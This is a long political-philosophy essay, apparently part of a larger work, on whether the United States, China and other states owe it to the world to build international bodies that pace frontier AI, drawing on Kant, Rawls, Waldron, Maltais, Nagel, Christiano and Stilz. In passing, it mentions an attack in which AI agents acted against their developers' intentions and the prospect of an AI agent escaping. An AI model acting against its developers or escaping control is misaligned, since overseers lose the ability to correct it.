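In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

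This testimony comes from people who know the industry from the inside, but "we can't slow down alone" is also a convenient thing for a company to believe. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his September essay. A rule that held everyone to the same pace might benefit the leader. Amodei's record also shows that "can't" is too strong. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and he says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The testimony is good evidence that slowing down alone hurts a company commercially, but weaker evidence that it is impossible.

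Anthropic's case is even weaker evidence about states, because much of the pressure on the company comes from OpenAI and Google, and one US law could slow all three at once. An international agreement is needed only for the pressure that would remain after every state with frontier AI developers had passed such a law.

### Regulating at home first

Domestic regulation has advantages because a national government already has courts, inspectors and power over the companies, and it can act without waiting for a treaty. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that governments should handle whatever they can at the national level, leaving the UN to concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents.

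*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the US government authorise several competing private bodies to certify that developers take more care than the law usually demands. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball prefers this to a single government regulator, which he expects to be slow to adopt new technology, short of money, and under pressure from every profession that AI threatens. He gives the example of the US agency that enforces chip export controls, which lacks adequate funds although both parties often support its work. An international regulator could easily have the same problems, with many more governments to satisfy.

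The scheme would give companies a reason to prevent misuse, but it would do little about a race. A developer that valued its lead more than legal protection could stay out, and nothing in the scheme would reassure China. Ball's stated aim is a "modicum of order" rather than complete control.

A state acting alone could also try to stop its rival from racing by denying it advanced chips. Ball doubts that this can work for long. He writes that smugglers have moved chips despite export controls, that the controls have pushed China to invest in its own chip industry, and that they are unlikely to stop an adversary from building frontier models. Bessent was more optimistic in November 2026, telling CNBC that China's own chips were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, the United States has some time to slow down without losing its lead, and less need for Chinese consent.

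Even some lawmakers behind domestic AI laws think more is necessary. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three US state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development are probably the only mechanisms that could prevent a catastrophe. But they addressed this appeal to the companies and did not ask for an international body.

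Domestic regulation is not enough when a government would accept a long delay only if its rival accepted one too. It is enough for precautions that take almost no time, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet, because these barely affect who is ahead. It would also be enough if pacing development were each frontier state's best choice whatever its rivals did, provided that each government recognised this and could justify the remaining risk to outsiders.

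### A deal between two governments

Two rivals can restrain each other without a worldwide organisation. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. But such deals have weaknesses. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating and complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same missiles.

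The United States and China have made a small start on AI cooperation. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. In mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

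The Straits Times reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing good practice in testing models before release. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that this had nothing to do with competition. The US government had tightened its limits on China's access to chips that same week.

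Two governments can regularly compare test results and warn each other of accidents without limiting how fast either country develops frontier AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would still be the best choice for each. In an assurance game, these exchanges could help, since the governments may come to trust each other enough to slow down. Each would still need a way to check that the other had done so.

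A bilateral deal could be enough to control the race to develop frontier AI if only two states were able to compete, both preferred coordinating their pace to racing, and each could verify what the other was doing. If a third country caught up, the two would have to bring it into the deal or risk losing the lead they had agreed not to compete for. Even if a deal between the United States and China worked, other countries, such as Kenya, would have no say in how much risk the two accepted on their behalf.

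## Do states have a duty of justice to create and enter common institutions?

Kenya would still have no say over the risk from AI even if the American and Chinese governments regulated their developers so well that no catastrophe ever happened. In one tradition of political philosophy, this is an injustice in itself, because people who can't avoid affecting one another have a duty to create common institutions and live under their rules, even if they never agreed to do so. Philosophers developed this argument to explain why individuals should live under a state, and later extended it to climate change. None of them was writing about AI, so each step needs checking before anyone applies the argument to it.

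### Kant on living side by side

Immanuel Kant called life without common laws and courts a state of nature. *Perpetual Peace* (1795) argues that a neighbour in this condition wrongs you even if he never attacks you, because only his goodwill protects you. On this view, you may demand that he either join you under a common law or move away. Kant's general rule is that "all men who can reciprocally influence each other must stand under some civil constitution".

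Kant didn't assume people are wicked. Two honest farmers can disagree about where the boundary between their fields runs. Without a court, the stronger farmer's opinion will prevail, and the weaker farmer can only hope it is fair.

This fills a gap in the argument from catastrophic risk, under which a frontier state need only reduce the risk to a justifiable level. Someone has to decide what that level is. If an American regulator decides, it is judging its own country's companies, and a farmer in Malawi can neither check nor appeal the decision.

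Kant thought that reason points towards a world republic with the power to enforce its laws. But he recommended only a voluntary league, a "negative surrogate" for that republic, because states already have laws of their own and have "outgrown compulsion from others". Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), explains why these views are consistent. Individuals in a state of nature have no legal order to lose, so Kant thought that even a bad state would be an improvement for them. Citizens of an existing state, however, may already have courts, rights and laws they made themselves. If states could force one another into a union, the strongest would write its terms and might destroy them. Even a well-meant forced union would override the citizens' right to decide for themselves.

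Kleingeld thinks Kant's ideal remained a federation with coercive powers, which states would enter freely once they agreed more about principles. *In Defence of Kant's League of States* (2010) argues that Kant preferred a voluntary league on principle. On both readings, states ought to join but nobody may force them to, so the duty is compatible with requiring their consent.

In 1800, the writer Friedrich Gentz pointed out that a league without force is weak because a treaty among free states lasts only until one of them has both the will and the power to break it. Kleingeld replies that a permanent place to bring complaints and seek arbitration can still prevent some conflicts. That seems right, but it supports a channel for reporting AI incidents better than it supports an agreement to slow AI development, because states would be much more tempted to cheat on a slowdown.

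### Rawls and Waldron on the natural duty of justice

The philosopher John Rawls gave Kant's idea its best-known modern form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that everyone has a natural duty of justice, which requires us to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us". It also requires us to help establish just institutions where they are missing, at least if we can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". The duty is natural in the sense that people have it even if they have not promised anything or accepted any benefit.

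The main attraction of this theory is that its rivals explain so little about why people should obey their state. Most never agreed to live under it, and few could easily leave. Benefiting from the state doesn't create a duty to obey it either, because strangers can't put you in their debt by doing you favours you never asked for. A better explanation is that other people depend on courts, police and taxes for their safety and rights, and you would undermine that protection by refusing to do your part.

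Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, defends Rawls's duty. Like Kant, he thinks people should first form a legal order with those nearby, because conflicts with them are the most frequent and dangerous, and nobody can wait until all of humanity agrees. That order is provisional, and people have to extend or rethink it as they begin to affect others further away. Waldron had land and other resources in mind, but a pathogen designed with AI or a swarm of hacking agents could give people on different continents the same reason to share a legal order.

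Waldron also limits the duty. An institution must be just and able to do its work, and there must be a good reason to support it rather than a rival. Nobody has a duty to support a lost cause, so a person needs some assurance that enough others will comply. These conditions excuse a state from supporting an AI body that everyone else ignores, but not from helping to create one that might work, because he thinks the duty covers establishing institutions as well as sustaining them.

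Even outsiders have some duties to a just institution. In 1985 French agents bombed a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour, and many people believe that French officials then encouraged the agents to lie in New Zealand's courts. The officials had never consented to New Zealand's laws or benefited much from them, but Waldron argues that everyone has a duty not to obstruct fair courts anywhere. Similarly, a government that stayed out of a just AI body would still do wrong if it bribed the body's inspectors.

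### Maltais's extension to the whole world

The political theorist Aaron Maltais applied this duty to climate change in *Global Warming and Our Natural Duties of Justice* (2008).

1. People everywhere are together damaging the climate on which they all depend.
2. No country can prevent this alone, because what matters is the world's total emissions.
3. Each country is tempted to let others bear the cost of cutting emissions, so voluntary or weakly enforced agreements, such as the Kyoto Protocol, will not achieve large cuts. Countries need an assurance that the others will comply.
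4. Only a common political authority can give that assurance.
5. People have a natural duty to create and support the political institutions that others need for their basic security.
6. They therefore have a duty, which they exercise through their states, to build a common authority over emissions.

The authority Maltais proposes would deal with emissions and leave states their other powers, so it wouldn't be a world government. He doesn't say how deep the cuts should be, and assumes only that we owe future people some consideration. He argues that without an institution able to carry out large cuts, the present generation can't choose to make them, so refusing to build one amounts to ignoring future people's interests. He thinks people alive today have a complaint too, because no country may prevent the rest of the world from making that choice.

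Maltais writes in *Global warming and the cosmopolitan political conception of justice* (2008) that a state which cuts its own emissions but won't support the common project still fails in its duty. He compares it to a citizen who violates nobody's rights but won't contribute to the institutions that protect them. If he is right, a state with frontier AI developers can't fulfill its duty by regulating them while rejecting every kind of global governance.

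However, the argument doesn't establish as much as Maltais wants. He makes a good case that states should help to make a collective choice possible, but the claim that they must obey whatever the institution chooses goes further. He leaves the design of the authority open, saying only that it would have to represent people fairly and divide the burdens fairly. His argument therefore supports a duty to negotiate and help create a body much more firmly than a duty to comply with its decisions.

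The claim that only a common authority can give enough assurance also has a problem. If the frontier states are in an assurance game, reliable inspection would be enough, and Maltais's reasoning would support a body with inspectors and no power to punish.

### Nagel on justice without a sovereign

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, holds that demands for equal opportunity and a fair distribution of wealth arise only among people who live under a common sovereign. He reasons that a state forces its members to obey and acts in their name, so it has to justify itself to each of them as an equal. Foreigners are not in that position, and he thinks humanitarian concern and bargaining govern relations between states. He agrees that global institutions could be useful, including for the climate, but denies that anyone is "morally obliged to expand their moral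 vulnerabilities" by entering a political relationship that would give foreigners new claims on them.

Maltais replies that Nagel undermines his own position by accepting that people have duties to a state they never chose. Nagel holds that they have these duties because they must accept peace and a legal order with "whatever community offers itself". For most people, the accident of birth settles which community that is. Maltais argues that if an accident can create such a duty, so can a shared danger, and that only a global community can deal with climate change. Nagel says that morally motivated people can support just global institutions if these ever become possible, but Maltais answers that people can make them possible.

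A simpler reply in the case of AI is that Nagel was writing about social and economic justice. Someone who denies that Americans owe Malawians a share of their wealth can still accept that Americans shouldn't risk killing Malawians. An AI safety body would exist mainly to control that risk, so a state could have a duty to help create one even if Nagel is right about equality.

Nagel's worry about new claims of justice matters for powerful bodies. The World Trade Organization doesn't claim a moral right to make states stay, and any member may leave, so on his view its members don't owe one another equal shares of anything. An AI body that set standards and sent inspectors by agreement would be much the same. A body that could stop training runs over a member's objections would be more like a state, and its members could reasonably demand an equal voice and a fair division of the costs.

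Still, wanting to avoid such demands is a poor excuse when a state is already endangering others. If a factory owner pollutes a river and refuses to talk to the villagers downstream because he might have to pay for a filter, they still have a claim against him.

Nagel also expects effective but illegitimate global institutions to come before just ones. This could easily happen with AI, if the frontier states built a body for themselves and other countries later demanded a vote. Cohen and Sabel's *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (2006) disputes the underlying claim that global justice must wait for a global state. Even if Nagel's prediction is correct, it does not give Kenya a duty to obey an unfair body in the meantime.

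### Simmons's institute

A. John Simmons, another American philosopher, doubts that a natural duty could tie anyone to a particular institution. He imagines that some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, finds jobs for philosophers and distributes its benefits with perfect fairness. It then writes to Simmons, who has never heard of it, and asks him to pay his dues. He doesn't think he owes it anything, because "people cannot simply force institutions on me, no matter how just".

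Waldron agrees about the institute, but says it is just only in the sense that it treats its members fairly, and that justice doesn't require anyone to provide the services it offers. If the Montanans had founded the only effective organisation helping homeless people to get what they were entitled to, he thinks we might have a duty to send it a cheque. He suspects that some of the discomfort with this conclusion comes from bad faith about justice.

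An AI body would have a stronger claim than either organisation, because a frontier state permits the activity that creates the danger. Such a state is more like a driver who objects to traffic laws because he never joined the traffic authority than a bystander asked for a donation.

A second version of Simmons's objection concerns loyalty to one's own country. If the duty is to support just institutions as such, a New Zealander seems to owe as much to France as to New Zealand. Waldron answers that New Zealand's institutions exist to settle claims among people in New Zealand, so those people have a special duty to accept the institutions' decisions. *Philosophy 33*, a set of Pomona College course notes, suggests that this is circular because the state makes rules for a certain group and then gives itself the job of applying them.

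Whether or not that criticism succeeds against states, it is much weaker against a worldwide AI body. The people with a stake in such a body's decisions are those whom frontier AI could harm, and they face that risk whether or not any institution exists. If the body were open to all of them, its defenders wouldn't have to explain why it binds New Zealanders but not the French.

Simmons is still right that the natural duty doesn't determine which body states should join. If a UN agency and a Chinese-led organisation both offered to govern frontier AI development, states would need further reasons to choose between them. Until a suitable body exists, their duty is to help create one.

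*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* objects instead that Waldron confuses the duty of justice with the duty not to harm. This hardly matters for the United States and China, because they have both duties. It matters more for a country like Norway, which imposes almost none of the risk. Norway's duty would have to rest on others' need for the institution and its own ability to help build it without an unreasonable burden. That is a real reason, but a weaker one than a frontier state has.

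### Rawls on what peoples owe one another

Rawls himself didn't extend his theory of justice to the world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked what rules independent peoples could accept, rather than what individuals everywhere owe one another. He rejected any permanent scheme for redistributing wealth between countries. He thought a people's wealth depends mostly on its own culture and policies, so a people that chose to work and save shouldn't have to keep paying for one that chose differently. He also gave great weight to peoples' independence. As Maltais reads him, peoples may delegate powers to a global authority but can't have a duty to do so.

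Maltais objects that Rawls is inconsistent. At home Rawls requires the state to justify its power to each citizen as an equal, but abroad he protects the independence of peoples whose governments don't treat their members as equals. Maltais thinks a liberal who believes in the equal worth of every person can't let the existing customs of peoples rule out a global authority in advance. The criticism is serious, but many followers of Rawls would answer that tolerating these societies doesn't mean approving of them.

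A more effective argument uses Rawls's own reasoning. Malawians did nothing to cause their exposure to a dangerous American model. If each people should live with the results of its own choices, Americans shouldn't impose the risks of their choices on Malawians. The case for an AI safety body therefore doesn't depend on the redistribution that Rawls rejected.

His concern for independence is harder to answer, because any body with real powers limits the peoples who join it. Anna Stilz and Thomas Christiano, among others, have examined when self-government gives a people a right to refuse to join.

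### What changes when AI replaces climate

The most obvious difference is that almost every part of the economy emits greenhouse gases, whereas a small number of companies develop frontier AI. Maltais thinks voluntary cooperation on climate fails partly because the polluters are so numerous and have such different interests. He contrasts this with the ozone layer, which states have protected much more successfully. AI is closer to the ozone case, since relatively few chemical companies made the gases that did the damage. This weakens the argument for a strong global authority, because national laws and a verified deal between a few governments might control most of the risk.

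The small number of developers also makes the danger one-sided. Nearly everyone contributes something to climate change, but Malawians contribute nothing to the risk from frontier AI. Kant's rule is about people who can influence each other, which describes the United States and China better than the United States and Malawi. But it would be strange if Malawians had less of a complaint because they couldn't threaten anyone in return. Kant objected to living at the mercy of someone else's goodwill, and Malawians do so more completely than the Chinese. The case for giving Malawians a say is therefore stronger for AI than for climate, even though the case for binding them with rules is weaker. Malawi would still have a duty not to shelter developers who wanted to escape the rules elsewhere.

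AI also changes much faster. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and it took effect in 2005. AI models went from beating the UK AI Security Institute's small test network to beating its hardest one within eight months. An AI treaty that took as long as Kyoto would probably regulate models that nobody used any more. This is a reason to begin soon with a modest body that can revise its own standards, rather than write detailed limits into a treaty. Waldron similarly thinks people should settle urgent conflicts provisionally instead of waiting for a complete legal order.

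The timing of the harm makes cooperation on AI easier in one way than cooperation on climate change. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to later generations, so the present generation as a whole may prefer to do nothing. An AI catastrophe could kill the people who failed to prevent it. Governments therefore have more selfish reasons to cooperate on AI, and may need less coercion.

Disagreement about the harm is a bigger difficulty. Climate negotiators have a measured limit and can argue about how to share it. *Mitigation Duties* cites 2022 figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to which the world could emit no more than another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. But nobody knows how much computing power the world can safely use to train AI, and experts disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe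 is.

Disagreement about how large the risk is weakens the case for a body that sets strict limits, since it might set them in the wrong place, but strengthens the case for one that investigates and settles disputes. Kant thought honest disagreement was a reason for common institutions, and Maltais argues that disagreement about what we owe future people is a reason to decide together. The danger must still be credible. Someone who feared that radio telescopes would attract hostile aliens couldn't oblige every state to join a telescope authority. The evidence of danger from frontier AI is already much better than the evidence for that fear, even if it doesn't settle how large the risk is.

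Security rivalry can count against a duty to join as well as for it. Reducing emissions is expensive but seldom makes a country easier to attack, whereas slowing AI development might. Rawls's duty to establish new institutions applies only if the burden is not too great, and Waldron's requires an assurance that enough others will comply. Both conditions would allow a frontier state to refuse to let an international body halt its training runs while its rival was free to continue.

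Yet Kant's argument was itself about fear between armed rivals. He complained that standing armies provoke other states to arm themselves without limit, and he wanted states to abolish them "in time". He allowed rulers to delay if acting too soon would defeat the purpose, provided they never lost sight of the goal. A similar rule seems right for AI. The United States may wait to accept a power to halt development until it can verify that China would stop too, but in the meantime it should help work out how to verify this, and China has the same duty. The American dialogue with China could contribute to that work. But at the Security Council the United States ruled out any new global structure, which goes well beyond delay.

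## May a people decline in the name of self-government?

American officials present their refusal as a defence of growth and national leadership, and sometimes of sovereignty. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). "I'm not going to stifle growth," he said of AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He added that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely and that America would stay ahead safely and responsibly.

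Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state responsible for economic growth, had already argued for "innovation sovereignty" in June. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he contrasted it with "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its own technology. Helberg measures sovereignty by "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", which he thinks governments achieve by letting companies and researchers work with trusted partners abroad. At the same event, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the United Nations and in China's World AI Cooperation Organization. He added that companies, not governments, had built the frontier of American technology.

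China's stated position is friendlier to international bodies. China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though at the Security Council it also defended each country's freedom to choose its own AI technology. The two views are consistent, but not opposing oversight is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to let inspectors into Chinese data centres.

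None of this is an argument from self-government. Innovation sovereignty is the ability to invent things, which a country could have even if its citizens had no say in anything. Helberg also accepts that this ability depends on foreign partners, so he can't object to dependence on other countries as such. A better case for refusing starts from the citizens.

### The case for refusing

Binding international rules take decisions away from the people who have to live with them. Suppose Congress passes a law that allows a certain kind of training run, after a long public debate, and voters re-elect the members who supported it. An international board then orders a company to stop such a run. Americans who disagree can't vote the board out, and few of them will know who sits on it. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, the philosopher Christiano (2015) wants to limit states' freedom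 to refuse, but he agrees that states are still by far the most important means of making power on this scale accountable to ordinary people.

Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, explains what citizens would lose. She voted for John Kerry in the 2004 US presidential election, but she accepted George W. Bush as president because she shared a commitment to the constitutional procedure that chose him. If a foreign country had invaded and installed Bush, she would have had no such reason to accept him. Stilz calls this alien coercion, which is coercion that bears no relation to the judgments, priorities and values of the people subject to it. An American might likewise accept an AI licensing law she had opposed if Congress passed it, but resent the same rule if foreign officials imposed it.

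The power to refuse also protects weak states from strong ones. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, quotes the legal scholar Samantha Besson, who values consent because it lets "small and weak states" resist domination by large ones. Majority voting might not protect them. Christiano imagines China and Vietnam deciding on a treaty by a majority of their combined populations, where the Chinese could outvote the Vietnamese by about fourteen to one. For Kenya, the right to refuse may be its main source of bargaining power in talks where the United States and China have the models, the chips and most of the money.

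A government is also a kind of trustee. It holds power on behalf of its citizens and answers to them for how it uses that power, so it should be slow to hand it to people who answer to someone else. Pavel adds that consent guards against paternalism by stopping outsiders from imposing rules on a people for its own good.

Nobody yet knows how best to govern frontier AI. If every country has to follow the same rule and that rule is mistaken, no country will have a better one for the others to copy. Christiano thinks this kind of uncertainty is a good reason to let states join and leave international arrangements, since different groups of states can then try different solutions.

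### Other peoples govern themselves too

These arguments are convincing about a people's own affairs, which include much of AI policy. Americans should decide whether their schools use chatbots and how their courts treat AI-generated evidence. But an American training run that could cause a catastrophe in Malawi is also Malawi's affair.

A government is like a trustee for its people, and a trustee has no more rights against others than the person he acts for has. If an individual American may not expose Malawians to a grave and unjustified risk, American voters can't authorise their government to permit it on their behalf.

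Pavel argues that unlimited freedom to refuse makes sovereignty less secure, because every other state has the same freedom. She cites Canada, which withdrew disputes over North Atlantic fishing from the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and two days later adopted a law that allowed it to board Spanish and Portuguese vessels in international waters. Because Canada could withhold its consent, Spain had no impartial court to protect its rights. Pavel concludes that states need some common rules that none of them can opt out of, and she would let majorities decide in fields such as climate change and the use of force.

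AI isn't on her list, but the argument fits it well. Malawi's right to refuse treaties doesn't protect it from a dangerous American model, because nobody needs Malawi's consent to build one. This doesn't mean Malawians should vote in American elections. Stilz argues in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) that self-determination supports rights to autonomy, rather than a vote for everyone a decision affects. Malawians can demand that other peoples respect the conditions under which they govern themselves.

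### Christiano's limits on refusal

Christiano keeps state consent as the main basis of international rules, but denies that states may refuse a treaty at will when it pursues a morally mandatory aim, meaning a goal they are not free to give up. His mandatory aims are international security, protection from grave human rights abuses, avoidance of environmental catastrophe, relief of severe poverty and a decent trading system. He developed the account for climate change in *Climate change and state consent* (2015) and applied it to trade the same year.

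AI doesn't appear on that list, which he drew up a decade ago. But preventing an AI catastrophe is easy to include under security, as France did when it brought the subject to the Security Council. He calls aims mandatory because almost any moral view would recognise their importance and states have to cooperate to achieve them, and that reasoning also fits preventing an AI catastrophe. A government could dispute the need for cooperation on AI, but it would have to show that domestic rules or a race between rivals would keep the risk low enough.

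A state can normally turn down a treaty without explaining why. When the aim is mandatory, Christiano requires an explanation, and he accepts these grounds:

- The treaty would not help to solve the problem, and some alternative might be better. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (Christiano, 2016), he adds that the state must propose an alternative that is feasible in the circumstances.
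- Cooperation would have a crushing or severely unfair cost.

He also concedes in the *Replies* that a state may perhaps act alone if all the others are generally behaving badly, but he isn't convinced that they are today.

The state's explanation must be a good-faith view on which reasonable people can disagree, though it need not be correct. Christiano therefore rules out three kinds of refusal. An irrational refusal goes against the vast majority of scientific opinion, as when a government denies human-caused climate change. An unscrupulous one aims to benefit from other countries' efforts or to avoid any share of the burden. A self-defeating one wrecks a scheme that would serve everyone's aims by holding out for a different one. He compares this to a group of drivers who adopt better rules of the road while everyone else keeps to the old ones. A state that refuses on any of these grounds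 loses its immunity from obligations it hasn't accepted, and other states may pressure it to join.

The bar on irrational refusals rules out far fewer refusals over AI than over climate change. Christiano cites agreement among 97% of well-informed climate scientists, whereas AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction or something similarly bad range from zero to well over 50%. A government that thinks the risk is small is therefore not defying a scientific consensus. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can act against their developers' intentions, so it would be irrational to deny this, but few governments need to deny it in order to refuse.

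His argument for experimentation also needs a limit. If a country tries an unusual way of reducing poverty and fails, most other countries are no worse off, but if it leaves frontier developers alone and that fails, people everywhere could die. States should therefore be free to experiment with ways of controlling the danger, but not to leave it uncontrolled.

Another problem is who decides whether a refusal is reasonable. Christiano leaves this to the community of states, so for AI, China and the United States would be among the states judging each other's refusals. Neither would trust the verdict. Requiring states to give reasons is still worthwhile, because citizens and other governments can judge those reasons for themselves.

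### Stilz's account of sovereignty

Stilz bases a people's right to govern itself on its individual members' interest in avoiding alien coercion. This lets her answer critics who say a state can't have autonomy because it has no mind of its own. A university owns its buildings, although no student or professor does, and its ownership is justified because it serves its members. She thinks a state's right to govern itself works the same way.

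The interest in avoiding alien coercion has limits. If someone holds you back while you are trying to stab him, you can't complain that he is subjecting you to alien coercion. Stilz holds that a people's sovereignty likewise doesn't cover choices that threaten other peoples' secure use of their land, their basic justice or their self-government. A rich country whose emissions may make an island state uninhabitable is therefore not dealing with an internal matter. She reduces internal sovereignty to three claims:

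1. A people has a set of liberties that is compatible with the same liberties for others. These usually include choosing its constitution and regulating property and the economy.
2. Any foreign interference must serve a morally mandatory international purpose.
3. Any foreign interference must be horizontal, so that peoples deal with one another as equals, and must have multilateral authorisation.

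Foreign interference that meets these requirements is compatible with sovereignty, even if the state concerned objects. Stilz then gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an international climate authority to be legitimate, which means that it may make rules and attach costs to breaking them, and that others have a duty not to obstruct it:

1. The world needs the authority to define and enforce rules of mandatory cooperation, as part of a global order that secures equal self-determination for individuals and peoples.
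2. Its laws meet minimal conditions of justice.
3. A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples authorises it. This could mean, for instance, separate majorities in the Global North and the Global South.
4. Its powers are limited, so that peoples can still arrange their institutions according to their own priorities and values.

She leaves open whether anyone should try to build such an authority now. She thinks a government can speak for its people only if it protects their basic rights, responds to public opinion and gives them some way to remove it. Such a government doesn't need Western-style elections. Where a government fails this test, she would consult civil society groups from the country instead. Many would say the Chinese government fails it. If they are right, its refusal would carry less moral weight than a representative government's, but the interests of Chinese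 citizens would matter just as much.

Much of this applies to AI. Stilz's limits cover threats as well as actual harm, and an AI catastrophe could end a people's self-government as completely as rising seas could. Her fourth condition would allow an international body to set rules for dangerous training runs but not to tell countries how to use AI in their schools.

The voting rule fits AI less well than climate. Most of the peoples voting on a climate law would also have to obey it and bear some of the burden. In a vote to halt frontier training, the United States and China would bear most of the immediate burden, and more than 180 other countries could outvote them. Those countries have a great deal at stake because they bear the risk, but they might demand too much caution if the burden falls on someone else. Stilz designed the qualified majority to protect vulnerable groups, and the United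 States and China are hardly vulnerable. Requiring both of them to agree would solve the problem, but it would give each of them a veto.

Enforcement also differs between climate and AI. Stilz thinks pressure on a state that refuses unreasonably should not interfere directly with its rule inside its own territory. Other countries can charge a carbon tariff at their own borders, but they can't inspect an American data centre without going there. An AI body with inspectors would therefore need the cooperation of frontier states more than a climate body needs that of large emitters.

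Christiano and Stilz disagree about a state that has a reasonable objection and loses the vote. Suppose the United States sincerely believes that a licensing scheme would fail, offers a workable alternative and is outvoted. Christiano thinks it remains free to stay out, while Stilz thinks the scheme binds it if the scheme meets her conditions. Christiano's answer seems better for AI at present. Stilz could accept Bush's victory because she and other Americans already shared a commitment to the procedure, and no assembly of the world's peoples has that kind of support yet. She could plausibly reply that peoples have a duty to build such an assembly, but that duty would not yet require them to obey it.

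### Four reasons for refusing an AI body

Governments are likely to offer four reasons for staying out: the body would not work, its burdens are unfair, a rival would gain, and growth matters more. The first two can justify a refusal on either account. The third can do so only while the rival remains free to race, and the fourth fails as Trump stated it.

Christiano would accept a government's refusal to join if it sincerely believes the body would not work and suggests something better. A useless body would also fail Stilz's first condition. The United States could argue, for example, that direct talks with China will slow the race sooner than a UN agency that either country can obstruct. This would be a respectable reason if the talks dealt with verification. Supervision by the Department of Justice is a weaker alternative, because the department can investigate OpenAI but not a laboratory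 in Beijing.

The objection also has to be about a particular proposal. Nobody has yet drafted a charter for the institution that the September Call describes, so Trump can't have rejected it because of a flaw in its design. The United States also can't cite its own absence as the reason a body would fail, because if global governance is a myth only for that reason, the Americans could make it real by joining.

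Some states may prefer a different body, such as the one China has founded. Christiano expects rival organisations and objects to them only if the division defeats the common aim. Two bodies that tested models in different ways might learn from each other. But if they set different limits on training, developers could move to wherever the limits were looser, and a state that insisted on its own limits would undermine the purpose of setting them.

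Christiano also lets a state refuse because of the burden of joining, but only if that burden is crushing or severely unfair. A state can't stay out merely because its fee is slightly larger than it should be. The imaginary treaty that forbade Kenya to train large models while exempting the frontier states' military projects would clearly be unfair enough. Stilz's account would also justify refusing, since the treaty would hardly treat peoples as equals.

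A frontier state would find it harder to object that joining is unfair. American and Chinese companies would face most of the restrictions, but they are also responsible for most of the risk, and Stilz thinks that those who contribute more to a problem should bear more of the burden of solving it. The United States would, however, have a fair complaint if inspectors visited its laboratories and not China's.

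It may also be possible to correct an unfair burden. Stilz says that a poor country may reasonably insist on burning coal when it has no alternative, but not once others offer it help with renewable energy. Similarly, Kenya might reasonably refuse a limit on training its own models until the frontier states guaranteed it access to theirs. A state with this kind of objection should say what terms it would accept and keep negotiating.

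For a frontier state, the most serious of the four worries is that a rival would gain. Neither philosopher wrote with an arms race in mind, but Christiano would surely count military domination by a rival as a crushing burden. For Stilz, an agreement that exposed a people to such domination would fail to protect the self-government that justifies the agreement. The United States may therefore refuse to slow down while China races, or while nobody can check whether China is racing.

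The fear of falling behind a rival is no longer a good reason to stay out once the rival accepts the same limits and inspectors can verify them. A government that still stays out to race ahead is relying on its rival's restraint while refusing to restrain itself, which Christiano would call unscrupulous. The fear therefore supports joining on condition that the rival joins too, not rejecting every possible body in advance. It is also a poor reason to withhold a warning that an AI agent has escaped, though a state may leave out details that would help a rival attack it.

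The remaining reason to decline is economic growth. Trump's statement that he won't stifle it resembles a remark that Stilz attributes to the elder President Bush, who said of climate rules in 1992 that "the American way of life is not up for negotiation". She objects that Bush didn't acknowledge the burdens this way of life imposed on others. The same objection applies to refusing to slow AI because it will make Americans richer. Growth is a legitimate aim, and a people may normally choose its own economic policy, but it may not endanger others without justifying the risk to them. Slower growth also isn't a crushing cost for a rich country.

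An argument from growth could succeed if it appealed to an aim that everyone has to take seriously. Relief of severe poverty is on Christiano's list, so Malawi could reasonably reject a treaty that cut it off from AI tools its farmers and clinics needed. The United States could also appeal to the lives that a long halt might cost by delaying new medicines. But it would have to produce estimates and compare them with those of other countries, and its argument would apply only to a long halt. Sharing test results and reporting incidents would slow growth very little, so no government has a good reason based on growth to refuse a body that does only those things.

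## What must a body be like before states owe it their participation?

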